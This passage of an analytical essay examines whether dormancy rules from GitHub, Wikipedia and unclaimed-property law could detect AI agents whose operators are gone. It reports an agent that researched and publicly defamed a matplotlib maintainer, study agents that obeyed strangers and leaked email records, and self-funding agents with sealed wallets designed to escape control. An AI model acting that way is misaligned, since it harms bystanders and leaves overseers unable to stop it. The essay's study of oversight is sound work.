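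A company can guard against this by asking for evidence through a channel the agent does not control. The electronic transactions act's drafters mention a telephone call as a simple way to confirm someone's identity, but an agent with a synthetic voice might now answer the call. A security key that someone must physically touch is safer, as is a one-time code sent by letter if the agent has no access to the operator's post. Both can still fail, since a relative might touch the key or enter the code without understanding what it confirms.

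Requiring outside evidence also burdens owners who are alive and reachable. The investor may have bought her agent so that she would never have to answer such messages, and while she was alive its reply expressed her wishes accurately. A company could accept that reply for ordinary business and require her own confirmation once a year. If she did not confirm, the company would know only that she had not responded, so it should try another channel before interrupting an agent that might be paying her rent.

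## Software platforms that switch off automated jobs and bots after inactivity

Some software platforms already apply a dormancy rule to automation. GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, stops a project's scheduled jobs after 60 days of inactivity. English Wikipedia withdraws a bot's permission to edit after two years of inactivity. Both platforms have the same problem as a bank with recurring payments, because software can produce the activity they count.

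### GitHub's 60-day rule

A GitHub project is kept in a repository, which holds its files and a history of changes to them. The owner can add a workflow, a series of steps that GitHub's computers carry out automatically, and schedule it to run as often as every five minutes. According to GitHub's *Disabling and enabling a workflow*, GitHub disables scheduled workflows in a public repository after 60 days without repository activity. GitHub says it does this to prevent unnecessary runs, so its aim is to save computing power, not to find missing operators.

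GitHub does not define "repository activity" there or in *Events that trigger workflows*, which repeats the rule. A job's own runs almost certainly don't count, because otherwise the rule could never stop a job that ran at least once every 60 days. So a job that runs every five minutes could run 17,280 times in that period and still be disabled. Emelia (2025) described such a case on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list. A job that e-mailed summaries of GitHub activity to the list had stopped, apparently because its repository had gone 60 days without a commit.

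Commits therefore seem to count as activity. The rule doesn't require them to come from the owner, so a colleague's commit would presumably keep an automated job running after its owner has died.

GitHub's description of the rule does not promise a warning, and users report different experiences. In *PSA*, a discussion among users of the Julia programming language, one developer recalled that GitHub used to e-mail a link for keeping a job on. In a later e-mail, GitHub said it had already switched the job off and explained how to turn it back on. Adoptium, a project that distributes free versions of Java, complained that a job central to its work had been "silently disabled". It asked for notice in future and wondered whether the messages were going to someone at Eclipse, the foundation that hosts the project.

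According to GitHub's *Notifications for workflow runs*, messages about a scheduled workflow go to the person who created it, or to whoever last changed its schedule. If a notice that the workflow has been disabled goes to the same person, it may reach someone who left the project years ago. A bank that writes to an old address may at least learn that the address is out of date when the letter is returned.

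A stopped job can still appear to be working. LoopKit's *Automatic Update & Build* is a guide for people who build their own copy of Loop, an app that automates insulin delivery for people with diabetes. It warns that GitHub sends no e-mail when it disables the build job, and that a green check mark appears even beside a run that built nothing.

A person can restart a job by clicking a button on the project's page. Anyone with permission to change the repository can also restart it by committing a new schedule, and GitHub then links the job to that person's account. GitHub also accepts restart commands from other programs, so a restart does not prove that a person is present. Disabling a job deletes nothing, so a 60-day limit is easier to defend here than in a rule that sold someone's shares. A job disabled by mistake can still cause problems if nobody notices. Adoptium feared that the stoppage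 might affect a future release.

### Jobs that depend on a named employee's account

Another GitHub rule comes closer to testing whether an operator exists. GitHub links each scheduled workflow to a user account, called the "actor". In businesses that manage their employees' accounts centrally, the workflow runs only while the actor's account is active. If the employer closes a departing employee's account, her scheduled jobs stop until a colleague takes them over. Removing her from one team's GitHub organization does not stop them.

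This evidence is better than a commit because it comes from outside the job. An employer usually knows when somebody has left, just as it knows when to stop paying wages onto a payroll card. But the rule would not help with a developer who works alone, whose account may stay open long after she dies.

Switching off scheduled jobs automatically can also interrupt work that the business still needs. In *Scheduled actions in an enterprise*, an administrator who planned to schedule between 1,000 and 2,000 nightly workflows asked what would happen when the person who had scheduled them left. The administrator understood the rule at the time to cover anyone who left the organization, which is broader than GitHub's current version. The administrator wrote that re-enabling so many jobs by hand "just isn't a viable option", and it was unclear who would be told that they had stopped.

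### Wikipedia's bots and their operators

Wikipedia's bots are programs that edit automatically, for example to reverse vandalism. A group of volunteers must approve each bot's tasks, and the bot edits from its own account. Under Wikipedia's bot policy as of May 2024, a bot loses its authorization if neither it nor its listed operator has made an edit or other logged action for two years. The bot's approvals expire after a week's notice on a public noticeboard and the operator's talk page, and an operator who comes back must apply again.

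Because the bot and its operator must both be inactive, an edit by either preserves the authorization. Suppose an operator makes her last edit on 1 March 2022 and her bot keeps editing until 10 May 2027. Wikipedia could not withdraw the authorization under this rule until 10 May 2029, more than seven years after she was last active. The rule is therefore circular in the same way section 210(c) would be for AI agents, because the bot's own edits count as proof that it still has an operator. The rule removes unused permissions, but it can't identify a bot that is still running after its operator has gone.

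| What happens for more than two years | Scheduled job in a public GitHub repository | Wikipedia bot |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is active elsewhere on the site, but the repository or bot is not | Disabled after 60 days | Keeps its authorization |
| The operator is gone, and the job or bot keeps running | Disabled after 60 days if nothing in the repository changes | Keeps its authorization if it makes edits |
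| The operator is gone, and other people contribute | Probably keeps running | Loses its authorization if the bot is inactive too |
| Nobody does anything, and the job or bot is idle | Disabled after 60 days | Loses its authorization after a week's notice |

Other parts of Wikipedia's policy may do more to reveal a missing operator. The bot's page must prominently identify its operator, who must answer questions about the bot promptly or arrange for others to do so, and who should not reply from the bot's account. If an editor asks about a strange edit and gets no answer, the silence suggests that the operator is missing, but the two-year test does not count it. The policy sets no deadline for a reply, so it is unclear how long an operator can stay silent before breaking the rule.

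When a bot makes edits at other people's request, the policy also requires its operator to disclose who requested each edit and verify that person's identity "in a manner not easily faked". A hosting company would need a similar record to connect an AI agent's action with a recent instruction from its operator.

### When software supplies the activity

GitHub's rule is better than Wikipedia's at stopping a job that runs after its operator has gone, unless the software itself produces the activity GitHub looks for. Many users set up their software to do this. A June 2024 copy of Ecosyste.ms' *Repos*, a catalogue of open-source projects, listed 1,042 repositories that depended on one tool for producing such activity. Loop's build job also kept users' copies of the project active automatically. LoopKit reports that GitHub disallowed this in April 2025, and now tells users what they must do by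 hand.

The ban did not end the practice. devops-actions' *Keep Workflow Alive* (2026) lists the first release of another tool with the same aim, though only four repositories were using it in February. The two counts are weak evidence of how common such tools are now, because the second tool was new.

In *Account Locked (tanmaydesai07)*, an engineering student describes using a scheduled GitHub job to keep free apps awake around the clock on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and applications. The student believed Hugging Face had locked the account because of the job, and apologized for misunderstanding its limits on free computing.

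The student, Emelia and the Adoptium team were clearly still there, and in each case the interruption prompted them to come forward. Pausing an agent could therefore show that it still has an operator, which its activity log can't, because an attentive operator is likely to notice and object. Silence after a pause would be weaker evidence that the operator is gone, because the operator may not have noticed, especially if the stopped job still shows a green check mark.

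People automate the activity because GitHub's rule is most inconvenient for owners whose jobs work well. Finished software may need no changes for months but still benefit from a nightly check. The Julia developers had one such job, CompatHelper, which proposes updates when the other software a package relies on changes. GitHub may disable it because nobody is watching the project, which is when it is most useful.

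Keeping such a job running by hand takes about six actions a year, or about 300 for someone with 50 quiet repositories. She could instead automate the activity once, and software can satisfy the rule as long as the platform accepts any recorded event without checking who caused it. A Wikipedia bot operator has much less reason to look for a workaround, because one edit every two years is enough. A platform that shortens its dormancy period to catch abandoned jobs sooner may therefore encourage more owners to automate this activity.

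This also weakens the evidence for everyone else. Suppose an attentive operator has a 90 percent chance of producing some activity in a 60-day period, and an abandoned repository has a 2 percent chance because a stranger may contribute. Activity is then 45 times as likely if the operator is present. Now suppose that 30 percent of operators in both groups have automated it, and that the automation never fails. The chances become

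0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.93 if the operator is present, and

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.314 if she is gone.

Activity is now only about three times as likely if the operator is present as if she is absent. The numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the test can lose its value even when most operators do not use a workaround. A platform that could identify and ignore the automated events would recover most of that value.

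### Small payments that keep a bank account active

Bank customers get similar advice. IBTimes UK's *Idle Bank Accounts At Risk* describes how Katelyn Fugate opened a savings account for her young son and found years later that the bank had closed it as dormant. The bank told her it had sent the money to the state, but the state's database did not show it. Ted Rossman, an analyst at the financial website Bankrate, recommends making a small transaction now and then to prevent such losses. According to the article, some people link a small subscription to an unused account, while others schedule automatic transfers.

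According to the same article, only actions the customer initiates reset the inactivity period, so automatic deposits and system transfers do not count. In fact, the rule varies by state. A recurring payment the customer authorized keeps the account active under the uniform act and in Wisconsin, but not in Illinois or Iowa.

A recurring payment may also help with a bank's own inactivity fees, which depend on the bank's terms, not state law. Rossman says some banks flag accounts after as little as six months, and the article puts the usual fee at $5 to $20 a month. A $10 monthly fee starting after six months would use up a $300 balance by the end of the third year, when the state might otherwise have taken custody of it.

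The transfers are a reasonable workaround for a living customer who wants to keep her savings. But they would continue after her death and, under the uniform act, delay the state's search for her heirs. Logging in once a year would protect her just as well, and the logins would stop when she died unless she had given a program her password.

### Somebody had to set it up

One argument for tolerating these workarounds is that somebody had to set them up. A developer who installs such a tool has learned about the 60-day rule and decided that her automated job should continue, so she appears more attentive than most. If GitHub then disables the job, it overrides her deliberate choice.

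Automating a repository's activity shows only that the maintainer was there when she set it up. Suppose she does this on 1 May 2024 and dies on 20 May. If GitHub counted the set-up as her last act, as Illinois does with the first authorization of a recurring payment, it would disable the job on 30 June. If GitHub also counts the automated activity, the job could still be running in 2030, and the repository's history would look the same as if she were alive.

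In some cases the set-up is weak evidence even of a past choice. Loop's users appear to have received the workaround as part of the project they copied, so some may never have known about it. They resemble the Florida policyholders whom the law treats as having chosen automatic premium loans. An AI agent with permission to change its own repository could install such a tool to keep its job running without being instructed to by its operator.

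How much this matters depends on the purpose of the rule. GitHub wants to avoid unnecessary runs, and a dead developer's job may still be useful to thousands of people, so GitHub might reasonably let it continue. Someone harmed by an AI agent needs a person who can stop it now, and the developer who started it in 2024 may no longer be able to.

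## An AI agent's activity log read under the legal test

An AI agent, unlike a scheduled GitHub job, may rewrite its own instructions, so its log mixes automatic events with entries that look like decisions. With OpenClaw, free software for running agents on a personal computer or rented server, it can be hard to tell which of those entries come from the operator.

### What keeps an OpenClaw agent running

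An OpenClaw agent runs on a schedule called a heartbeat. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the software prompts the model every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of login. The prompt is an instruction to read a checklist file, follow it, and reply with a fixed phrase if nothing needs attention. OpenClaw discards that reply. If the checklist is empty, OpenClaw skips the run to save money. If the file is missing, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do. Heartbeats are on unless the operator turns them off, so she may never have chosen the schedule.

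*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week laboratory study of OpenClaw agents. An agent can edit the files that hold its memory, personality and operating instructions. An operator can ask for such a change in a chat, or add a line to the heartbeat prompt that tells the agent to update its checklist whenever the list goes stale.

The operator pays for the machine and usually for the model. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat uses about 100,000 tokens if it includes a long conversation history and 2,000 to 5,000 if it starts fresh. At 48 heartbeats a day, the total is about 4.8 million tokens with the history and at most 240,000 without it. An operator who had forgotten her agent would be much more likely to notice the larger bill.

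She can talk to the agent through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, but she may hear little from it because OpenClaw does not send heartbeat results to anyone by default. The default prompt is partly meant to make the agent occasionally ask whether the human needs anything, but that message reaches her only if she has set a destination for it. OpenClaw's description of heartbeats includes nothing that would make the agent stop if she never answers.

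### Ten log entries under three tests

Suppose a woman rents a server in January 2026 and runs an agent on it that answers e-mail for her shop. The table shows ten invented entries from the agent's log. Assume for now that one company sees every entry and acts as the holder. The two legal columns apply the law only by analogy. The last column applies a stricter test, which accepts an act only if a person proved her identity at the time in a way the agent could not have done for her.

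| Date in 2026 | Log entry | Uniform act | Illinois rule | Authenticated human act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Operator logs in to the server account with a physical security key | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| 20 April | Operator approves a $40 purchase with the same key | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| 9 May | Agent adds a daily price check to its own instructions | Doubtful | Does not count | Does not count |
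| 11 June | Operator answers the agent's question in a chat app: "go ahead" | Counts | Probably counts | Does not count |
| 2 July | A stranger e-mails the agent, which does what he asks | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| 15 July | The hosting company moves the agent to a new server | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| 2 September | A new card replaces the expired one | Counts if she entered it | Counts if she entered it | Counts if she used her key to enter it |
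| 19 September | Automatic $25 top-up of model credit | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| 1 October | Monthly hosting charge of $20 | Arguably counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| 7 October | Scheduled wake-up at 3 a.m. | Counts if she set the schedule | Does not count | Does not count |

If the new card arrived automatically and the operator set the schedule herself, she counts as active on 7 October under the uniform act. Under Illinois law, she has been silent for 118 days, since her chat reply, and under the strict test for 170 days, since she approved the purchase. If she had died on 12 June, she would still count as recently active only under the uniform act.

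### Entries that are hard to classify

The wake-up is easy to mistake for a human act. OpenClaw sends the heartbeat prompt to the model as a user message, just as it sends what the operator types, although it flags the run internally. Hermes, another agent program, does much the same. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* explains that the scheduled prompt "fires as a normal user turn". A model provider that counted user messages could therefore record user activity every half hour, day and night.

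OpenClaw avoids this mistake when it checks whether a conversation has gone idle. It measures the idle period from the last real message from a user or channel, so replies to heartbeats do not extend the conversation. This is close to the Illinois rule, but it determines only when a conversation expires, and the agent keeps running afterward. It also seems to count messages from anyone who can write in the channel, not just the operator.

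The two payments raise different problems. The monthly charge resembles an account fee because the hosting company collects it itself, and the Illinois treasurer's rule lists posting fees as the holder's own activity. Under the uniform act, the operator could still argue that she authorized the charge when she gave the company her card. The top-up is more like a deposit, but its timing depends on how fast the agent spends its credit, so counting top-ups would make the operators of the busiest agents appear the most attentive.

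The agent's edit of 9 May resembles a change to an account profile, which Illinois counts as activity when the owner makes it. If the operator had asked for the price check that morning, her request would count, and the edit would only carry it out. If the agent was following an old instruction to keep its checklist current, the operator did nothing that day. The file history is the same in both cases, so the company would need to see what prompted the edit, which might be a heartbeat formatted as a user message.

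Her two-word reply is good evidence that somebody read the agent's question, but her phone may have stayed logged in to the chat app for months, and anyone holding it could have typed the same words. The Illinois treasurer accepts administrative activity only if the owner is authenticated, so the result there depends on how much weight a chat login deserves. The reply fails the strict test, which would also treat an operator as silent even if she supervised her agent by chat every day. She could avoid this by confirming one of her replies with her security key every month or two.

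The card entry shows only that the number changed. If the operator typed in the new number, she knew about the agent and was willing to keep paying for it. If her bank sent it to the hosting company automatically, she may have been dead for months. A card without automatic updates is more useful as evidence, because every few years it expires and the operator must either act or let the payments fail.

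### Which company could act as the holder

No single company would normally see this whole log. The server host, the model provider, the payment firm and any platform where the agent posts would each see part of it.

| Company | What it sees | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Logins to the server account, hosting charges, server moves | Pause the machine and keep its files |
| Model provider | Prompts and replies, including wake-ups, and top-ups | Refuse further requests |
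| Payment firm | Charges, the new card, the approved purchase | Refuse payments |
| Platform | Public posts, and complaints about them | Suspend the agent's account there |

The host is closest to a holder in the legal sense, because it has the program on its machines and can stop the program without destroying anything. But its records contain only one act by the operator, the login of 3 March, so on 7 October she would appear to the host to have been silent for 218 days. The model provider sees more, including what she tells the agent, but the agent may be able to switch to another provider if this one refuses further requests.

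The payment firm is the most likely to learn of her death, since an executor will normally deal with her bank accounts and cards. The firm probably does not know that the $20 charge keeps an AI agent running.

The companies could combine their evidence by sharing only dates. The payment firm would tell the host that the operator had authenticated herself on 20 April, without saying what she bought. This resembles the linked-account rules for banks, except that the accounts are with different companies, which would need a common way to identify her. Many customers might reasonably object to that. The arrangement would also miss agents that run on their operators' own computers, because those agents have no host.

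### How long the silence should last

A three-year dormancy period works for a forgotten savings account because the account does no harm in the meantime. An OpenClaw agent on its default schedule would wake about 52,560 times in that period. A shorter period would limit what the agent can do without an operator, but it would also wrongly treat more operators as gone when they have only been quiet.

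Suppose an attentive operator authenticates at random times, on average once every 30 days. The chance that she never does so in a given period of *T* days is e^(−T/30).

| Dormancy period | Chance that an attentive operator stays silent throughout | Wake-ups after the operator's last act |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 79% | 336 |
| 30 days | 37% | 1,440 |
| 90 days | 5% | 4,320 |
| 180 days | 0.2% | 8,640 |
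| 3 years | Practically zero | 52,560 |

The 30-day average is invented, and the real chances of silence would be higher for operators whose agents work well. Each percentage also covers only one period, and over several years a living operator has many opportunities to fall silent for 90 days.

India's two time limits for bank accounts suggest a way to soften this trade-off. A host might send a notice after 90 days, pause the agent two weeks later if nobody answered, and keep its files for years. It could use a shorter period for an agent that can publish or spend money than for one that sorts invoices. It could also send a notice immediately after a serious complaint from an outsider. Even so, a dormancy rule mainly limits how long an agent runs without an operator, and an agent can do damage within hours of its operator's last message.

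### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) notes in *12th February 2026* that the change answered a request, labeled "Good first issue", for a minor speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because matplotlib requires a human who understands each contribution. The agent then looked into his background and published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity.

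In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh described the agent as "of unknown ownership". He warned that no central actor could shut such agents down, because they run on free software installed on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

He later studied the agent's public activity on GitHub and reports, in the forensic installment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the agent worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. That pattern is good evidence that software did the work, but it doesn't show whether anybody was watching. A comment from the agent's account didn't settle the question, since it mentioned guidance from an operator but also seemed to claim that the agent had deployed itself. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece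 warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active and that nobody had claimed responsibility.

Shambaugh asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. The operator could stay anonymous and prove the agent was theirs by sending him a unique key, then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This works much like a claim for unclaimed property, but it shows only that the claimant controls the accounts and doesn't establish that the claimant is human. The agent also controlled those accounts, so it might have been able to pass the test itself.

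The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. Shambaugh quotes the operator's statement in a further installment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator calls the agent a social experiment and says the agent created and managed its own scheduled jobs. The operator mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want", and did not order the attack or read it before publication. When the agent passed on complaints about its behavior, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator also switched between models from different providers, so no one company saw everything the agent was doing.

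If a company had been able to see these messages, they would have counted as owner activity under the uniform act and probably in Illinois. Both tests would have correctly indicated that the agent had an operator. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, so somebody could have stopped the agent all along. Whether the agent would have passed the strict test is unknown, because the operator's statement does not give the date of their last login to the server.

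Shambaugh notes that the operator cannot be verified and that the only independent record of the agent's activity comes from GitHub. He estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack post without instructions or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI. The doubt about who wrote the post hardly affects the result of the test, because the agent had an operator in the first two cases and there was no agent in the third.

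Shambaugh also lists the post staying online after the agent had apologized as a sign of "no operator presence". By the operator's account, however, the operator was in contact with the agent and chose not to intervene. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that the operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. An outsider who treated inaction as absence would have been wrong here, much as a state is wrong to treat an investor as absent when she reads her statements and does nothing.

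The correct answer would still have been little use to Shambaugh. He needed someone who could take the post down that day, but only the agent had a known channel to its operator. Whether an operator can be reached depends on who is trying. A host that could contact the operator privately would have been much better placed than Shambaugh, whom the agent had attacked.

### Agents whose owners are known

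Rathbun's operator was anonymous, but an agent with a known owner can also go unsupervised. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, every agent had a named owner with administrative control over it, and some of these owners were among the 20 researchers who took part. One researcher told two agents that belonged to other people to answer each other's messages and add a follow-up question every time. The agents continued for at least nine days before an owner intervened, and one agent scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

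The exchange had used about 60,000 tokens when the researchers wrote it up. If OpenClaw counts tokens the same way, that is fewer than a single heartbeat uses when the history is long, so an owner who checked only her bill would probably have missed the exchange.

An earlier incident involved the opposite mistake. The owner saw two agents replying to each other, assumed they were in an endless loop and shut one down. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going. The owner could see the whole conversation and still mistook human activity for automatic activity, which suggests that a hosting company with partial records would make the same mistake fairly often.

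The agents also did most of what strangers asked. One gave a list of 124 e-mail records to a researcher who was not its owner. Such an agent could keep receiving new instructions from people long after its operator had died, and its log would make it look well supervised. Shapira and colleagues found that agents were vulnerable to impersonation, and they warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority. This is a good reason to prefer the strict test to one that accepts any message under the operator's name.

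The experiment also shows why it matters that somebody can take control of an agent. A researcher pressed an agent for over an hour to leave a chat server, and it agreed to go. Its owner, who could have ended the episode at any point, then told the agent that this was its server, and it immediately agreed to stay.

This is weak evidence about agents that run alone for months. Humans started most of the agents' actions, the scheduled jobs often failed, and the agents rarely pursued goals on their own even when told to. The researchers also set out to find vulnerabilities, not to measure how often they occur.

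Measuring supervision would require evidence that unclaimed property law does not need, such as how quickly an operator responds to a complaint.

### How many flags would be right

If few agents lack an operator, even a good test will mostly flag agents that have one. Suppose 200 of 10,000 agents lack an operator, and the test flags 190 of them. It also wrongly flags 980 of the other 9,800, or 10 percent. A 69-day period would produce roughly that error rate under the assumptions in the earlier table. All these figures are assumptions, since nobody has counted the agents without operators.

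Only 190 of the 1,170 flagged agents lack an operator, so about 16 percent of the flags are correct. Suppose the host then sends a notice, and 80 percent of the flagged agents' living operators reply, but no agent without an operator does. Those replies clear 784 agents and leave 386, of which 190, or 49 percent, lack an operator. The notice improves the result so much because it prompts operators to supply evidence that was missing from the log.

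| Assumptions | Flags that are right before the notice | Flags that are right after the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 200 operator-less agents, none answers | 16% | 49% |
| 200 operator-less agents, a fifth of those flagged answer | 16% | 44% |
| 20 operator-less agents, none answers | 2% | 9% |

The second row allows for agents that answer their operators' mail. If 38 of the 190 did so, the host would miss 48 operator-less agents instead of 10. A host that looked only at the proportion of correct flags would hardly notice, because that proportion would fall only slightly.

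The last row is more important. If only 20 agents in 10,000 lack an operator, more than nine in ten of the agents still flagged after the notice have one. A second notice through another channel would help. If half of the 196 living operators remaining in the first row answered it, the share of flagged agents without an operator would rise from 49 to 66 percent. The gain could be smaller, because people who ignored the first notice may well ignore the second.

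### Whom the test protects

Whether 49 percent is good enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and whom it harms. The Uniform Law Commission describes custodial escheat as holding property for the owner's benefit, and a mistake in either direction mainly harms the owner or her heirs.

A test for operator-less agents mainly protects people other than the operator. Pausing a supervised agent by mistake harms its operator and anyone who depends on it, but leaving an operator-less agent running can harm strangers who never agreed to the risk. An investor can reasonably accept the chance that her own account will one day be forgotten, but an operator cannot agree, on a maintainer's behalf, to the risk that the agent will defame that maintainer.

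Suppose that leaving an operator-less agent running does harm *H* on average, and pausing a supervised one does harm *L*. Pausing every flagged agent before the notice is worthwhile only if 190*H* > 980*L*, so *H* must be more than about five times *L*. After the notice, *H* needs to be only slightly greater than *L*. *H* may well be that large for an agent that can publish accusations or spend money. For one that sorts a shop's invoices, the harm to strangers is probably close to zero, and the host might do better to leave it running.

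The uniform act's generous list of indications of interest makes sense when owners bear most of the risk. Counting an agent's automatic payments as signs of an operator would be equally generous to operators, but outsiders would bear much of the risk. That risk to outsiders is the best reason to use the strict test for agents that can harm them, even though the test will interrupt some operators who were paying attention.

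The argument weakens when outsiders also depend on the agent, as they may depend on a scheduled job whose developer has died. The host would then have to consider what the agent does as well as whether it has an operator, a judgment a bank does not have to make about a savings account.

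## AI agents that earn their own running costs

An agent that earns its own income could run indefinitely, whereas the agent that answers e-mail for a shop would stop once the owner's card failed and its credit ran out. The self-funding agent may pay its hosting bill on time for years after its operator dies, and because the money never passes through her bank account, nobody who settles her estate will notice the payments. Automatic premium loans kept a dead woman's life insurance in force in much the same way, but only until they used up the policy's cash value.

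### How an agent can pay for itself

Banks open accounts for people and organizations whose identity they have checked. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, has no such check. Anyone with a wallet's private key, which is a long secret number, can spend the money in the wallet, and a program can use the key as easily as a person can. An agent can therefore support itself in four steps.

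1. It generates its key inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Neither the developer nor the host can then spend the agent's money.
2. It earns cryptocurrency by trading, selling services or issuing a token that people buy.
3. It spends the income on computing from sellers who accept cryptocurrency and do not ask for a name.
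4. If the wallet runs dry, the agent stops. Hu and Fangting call this bankruptcy, not death, because anyone who sends money can revive the agent, even decades later.

The third step is still uncertain. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site Bankless, describes Conway Cloud, which offers servers and AI models without requiring an account or an identity check. Customers pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that track a currency such as the dollar. The same project publishes Automaton, a free template for an agent that cuts its spending when money is short and stops when its balance reaches zero. According to Bankless, it is unverified whether Conway Cloud works at any meaningful scale. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected that such agents lengthen "the feedback loop between humans and AI".

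Payments by an agent that earns its own running costs are not evidence that it has an operator, because a wallet's key, unlike a payment card, never expires. Incoming money is not evidence either, because it may come from customers, speculators or a stranger who wants to keep the agent running.

A sealed key can also leave an attentive developer without control. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) mentions tee_hee_he, an agent whose passwords and wallet key existed only inside a sealed environment. No developer could act as the agent during the run, though a timed release would allow recovery later. If the developers could not stop it either, it had no operator for that period, even if they read every post. A test based only on signs of human interest would not have detected this. The timed release is a sensible safeguard because it returns control on a fixed date without proof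 that anyone has died or gone missing, but it works only if somebody is there to take over.

### What has run so far

The idea of software that earns its own running costs is older than today's AI agents. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a program that ran in 2022 on an Ethereum test network, where the currency has no real value.

On 25 December 2024, Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which supplies sealed computing, launched Spore.fun, a survival contest for AI agents in real markets. Hu and Rong (2025) studied it in *Spore in the Wild*, using the original agent's posts, blockchain records and two interviews with its developers. Each agent issued a token and promoted it on X, and the agent's survival depended on the token's total value. If that value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered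 settings. If it didn't reach $500,000 within a set time, such as 14 days, the rules required the agent to destroy itself.

The second generation had two agents, and the next three had six, four and one. By 18 May 2025 all 13 were gone, but the original agent was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. Hu and Rong don't report what its computing cost. At $15 a day, the allowance in a later experiment, the balance would last almost 21 years if it kept its value, though cryptocurrency is too volatile to count on that. Waiting for such an agent to run out of money would be a poor way to deal with a missing operator.

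The agent's activity would have revealed little about who was behind it. Hu and Rong collected 17,214 of its posts from January to April 2025, about 143 a day, and nearly 95 percent were replies to other accounts.

Even so, these agents had operators. The project's rules made humans spectators, but when automated traders began buying the offspring's tokens as soon as they appeared, the developers wrote patches to protect later generations. They also kept a "kill switch" that could end any agent. X could suspend the agents' accounts, and it required a verified phone number for accounts that used its developer tools. Somebody could therefore stop an agent, but Hu and Rong leave open who would be responsible for the losses of people who had bought its token.

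A later experiment suggests that most agents would struggle to cover their running costs without a speculative boom. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on a modified version of OpenClaw for about twelve weeks. The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to sustain itself before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers instead paid an allowance of $15 a day. In June a stranger paid $5, equal to eight hours of the allowance, for a book of essays that one agent had compiled and put up for sale.

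Masumori and colleagues blame the agents' low earnings on both the agents' limitations and an internet built for humans, where phone verification and puzzles keep programs out. Better models may earn more, but someone would still have to supply a phone number for verification. In this experiment, humans created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and could halt any agent.

The researchers also had to remove an instruction against pursuing self-preservation or acquiring resources from OpenClaw's default prompt. An ordinary agent whose operator dies may therefore not try to support itself, and would stop running when the operator's money ran out.

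The agents wanted a way to tell whether another account was an independent agent or a human feeding prompts to a model. One of them devised a "proof of life" that required an agent to get through a login check unaided, show a continuous record of running on its own budget, and have signatures from established agents. This is almost the reverse of an indication of interest, since it is meant to show that no human is doing the work. A host that saw such a proof might reasonably ask whether the agent had an operator, but the proof would not settle the question, because all six agents had people who could stop them.

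### Hu and Fangting's inheritance standard

Hu and Fangting imagine agents that nobody can stop. They call an agent that has lost its principal "feral", after domestic animals that return to the wild. Such an agent behaves as usual at first, but its model may change, its memory accumulates, and markets reward whatever brings in money, with nobody left to notice or correct the results.

Hu and Fangting's fictional standard, ERC-42424, requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a chosen heir. If the owner dies and neither the heir's claim nor a community vote produces a new owner, the agent passes to a commons. They compare this step to *bona vacantia*, the rule that gives ownerless property to the state. The transfer is closer to escheat in the strict sense than to custodial escheat, because the commons seems to become the agent's owner rather than its custodian.

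Two real Ethereum proposals supply parts of the design. ERC-8004 gives agents an identity and a reputation record. ERC-7878 lets someone leave tokens by will, and the tokens pass to the heir after an announcement of the death and a waiting period. Unlike tokens, an agent under the fictional standard would keep trading while its ownership was undecided.

Hu and Fangting then look for attacks on their own design, using language models to help with both attack and defense. Besides the thief who has a living owner declared dead, they consider someone who suppresses a true proof of death, which would leave a dead owner's agent with whoever had her keys. A transfer on death also gives somebody a motive to kill the owner. They respond by requiring more witnesses, delaying the transfer and letting the owner cancel it by proving that she is alive. The delay and the chance to cancel resemble the holder's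 notice to an apparent owner, and they should prevent many thefts as long as the owner hears of the claim in time.

These safeguards do not stop false owners. If only a verified human may own an agent, a false human identity becomes valuable, and an agent could be registered to somebody who does not exist. One of the paper's invented speakers has perfect paperwork for an agent but reports being "unable to arrange a meeting with the owner". Hu and Fangting conclude that they could always add a stronger check, but that none would end the contest.

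The same people wrote both the rules and the attacks, so the exercise shows how such a standard could fail, but not how often it would. It still gives good reason to distrust a name in a register. More useful evidence would be the date when somebody last reached the owner, and whether the owner could stop the agent at that time.

The standard also has more ordinary gaps. Hu and Fangting leave open what happens if an heir refuses an agent, as she might if it came with debts or lawsuits. They also acknowledge that compliance would be voluntary for agents. Like the SAFER Act, the standard does little about an owner who is alive but has forgotten what she owns.

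### Fagan on lost, mislaid and escaped property

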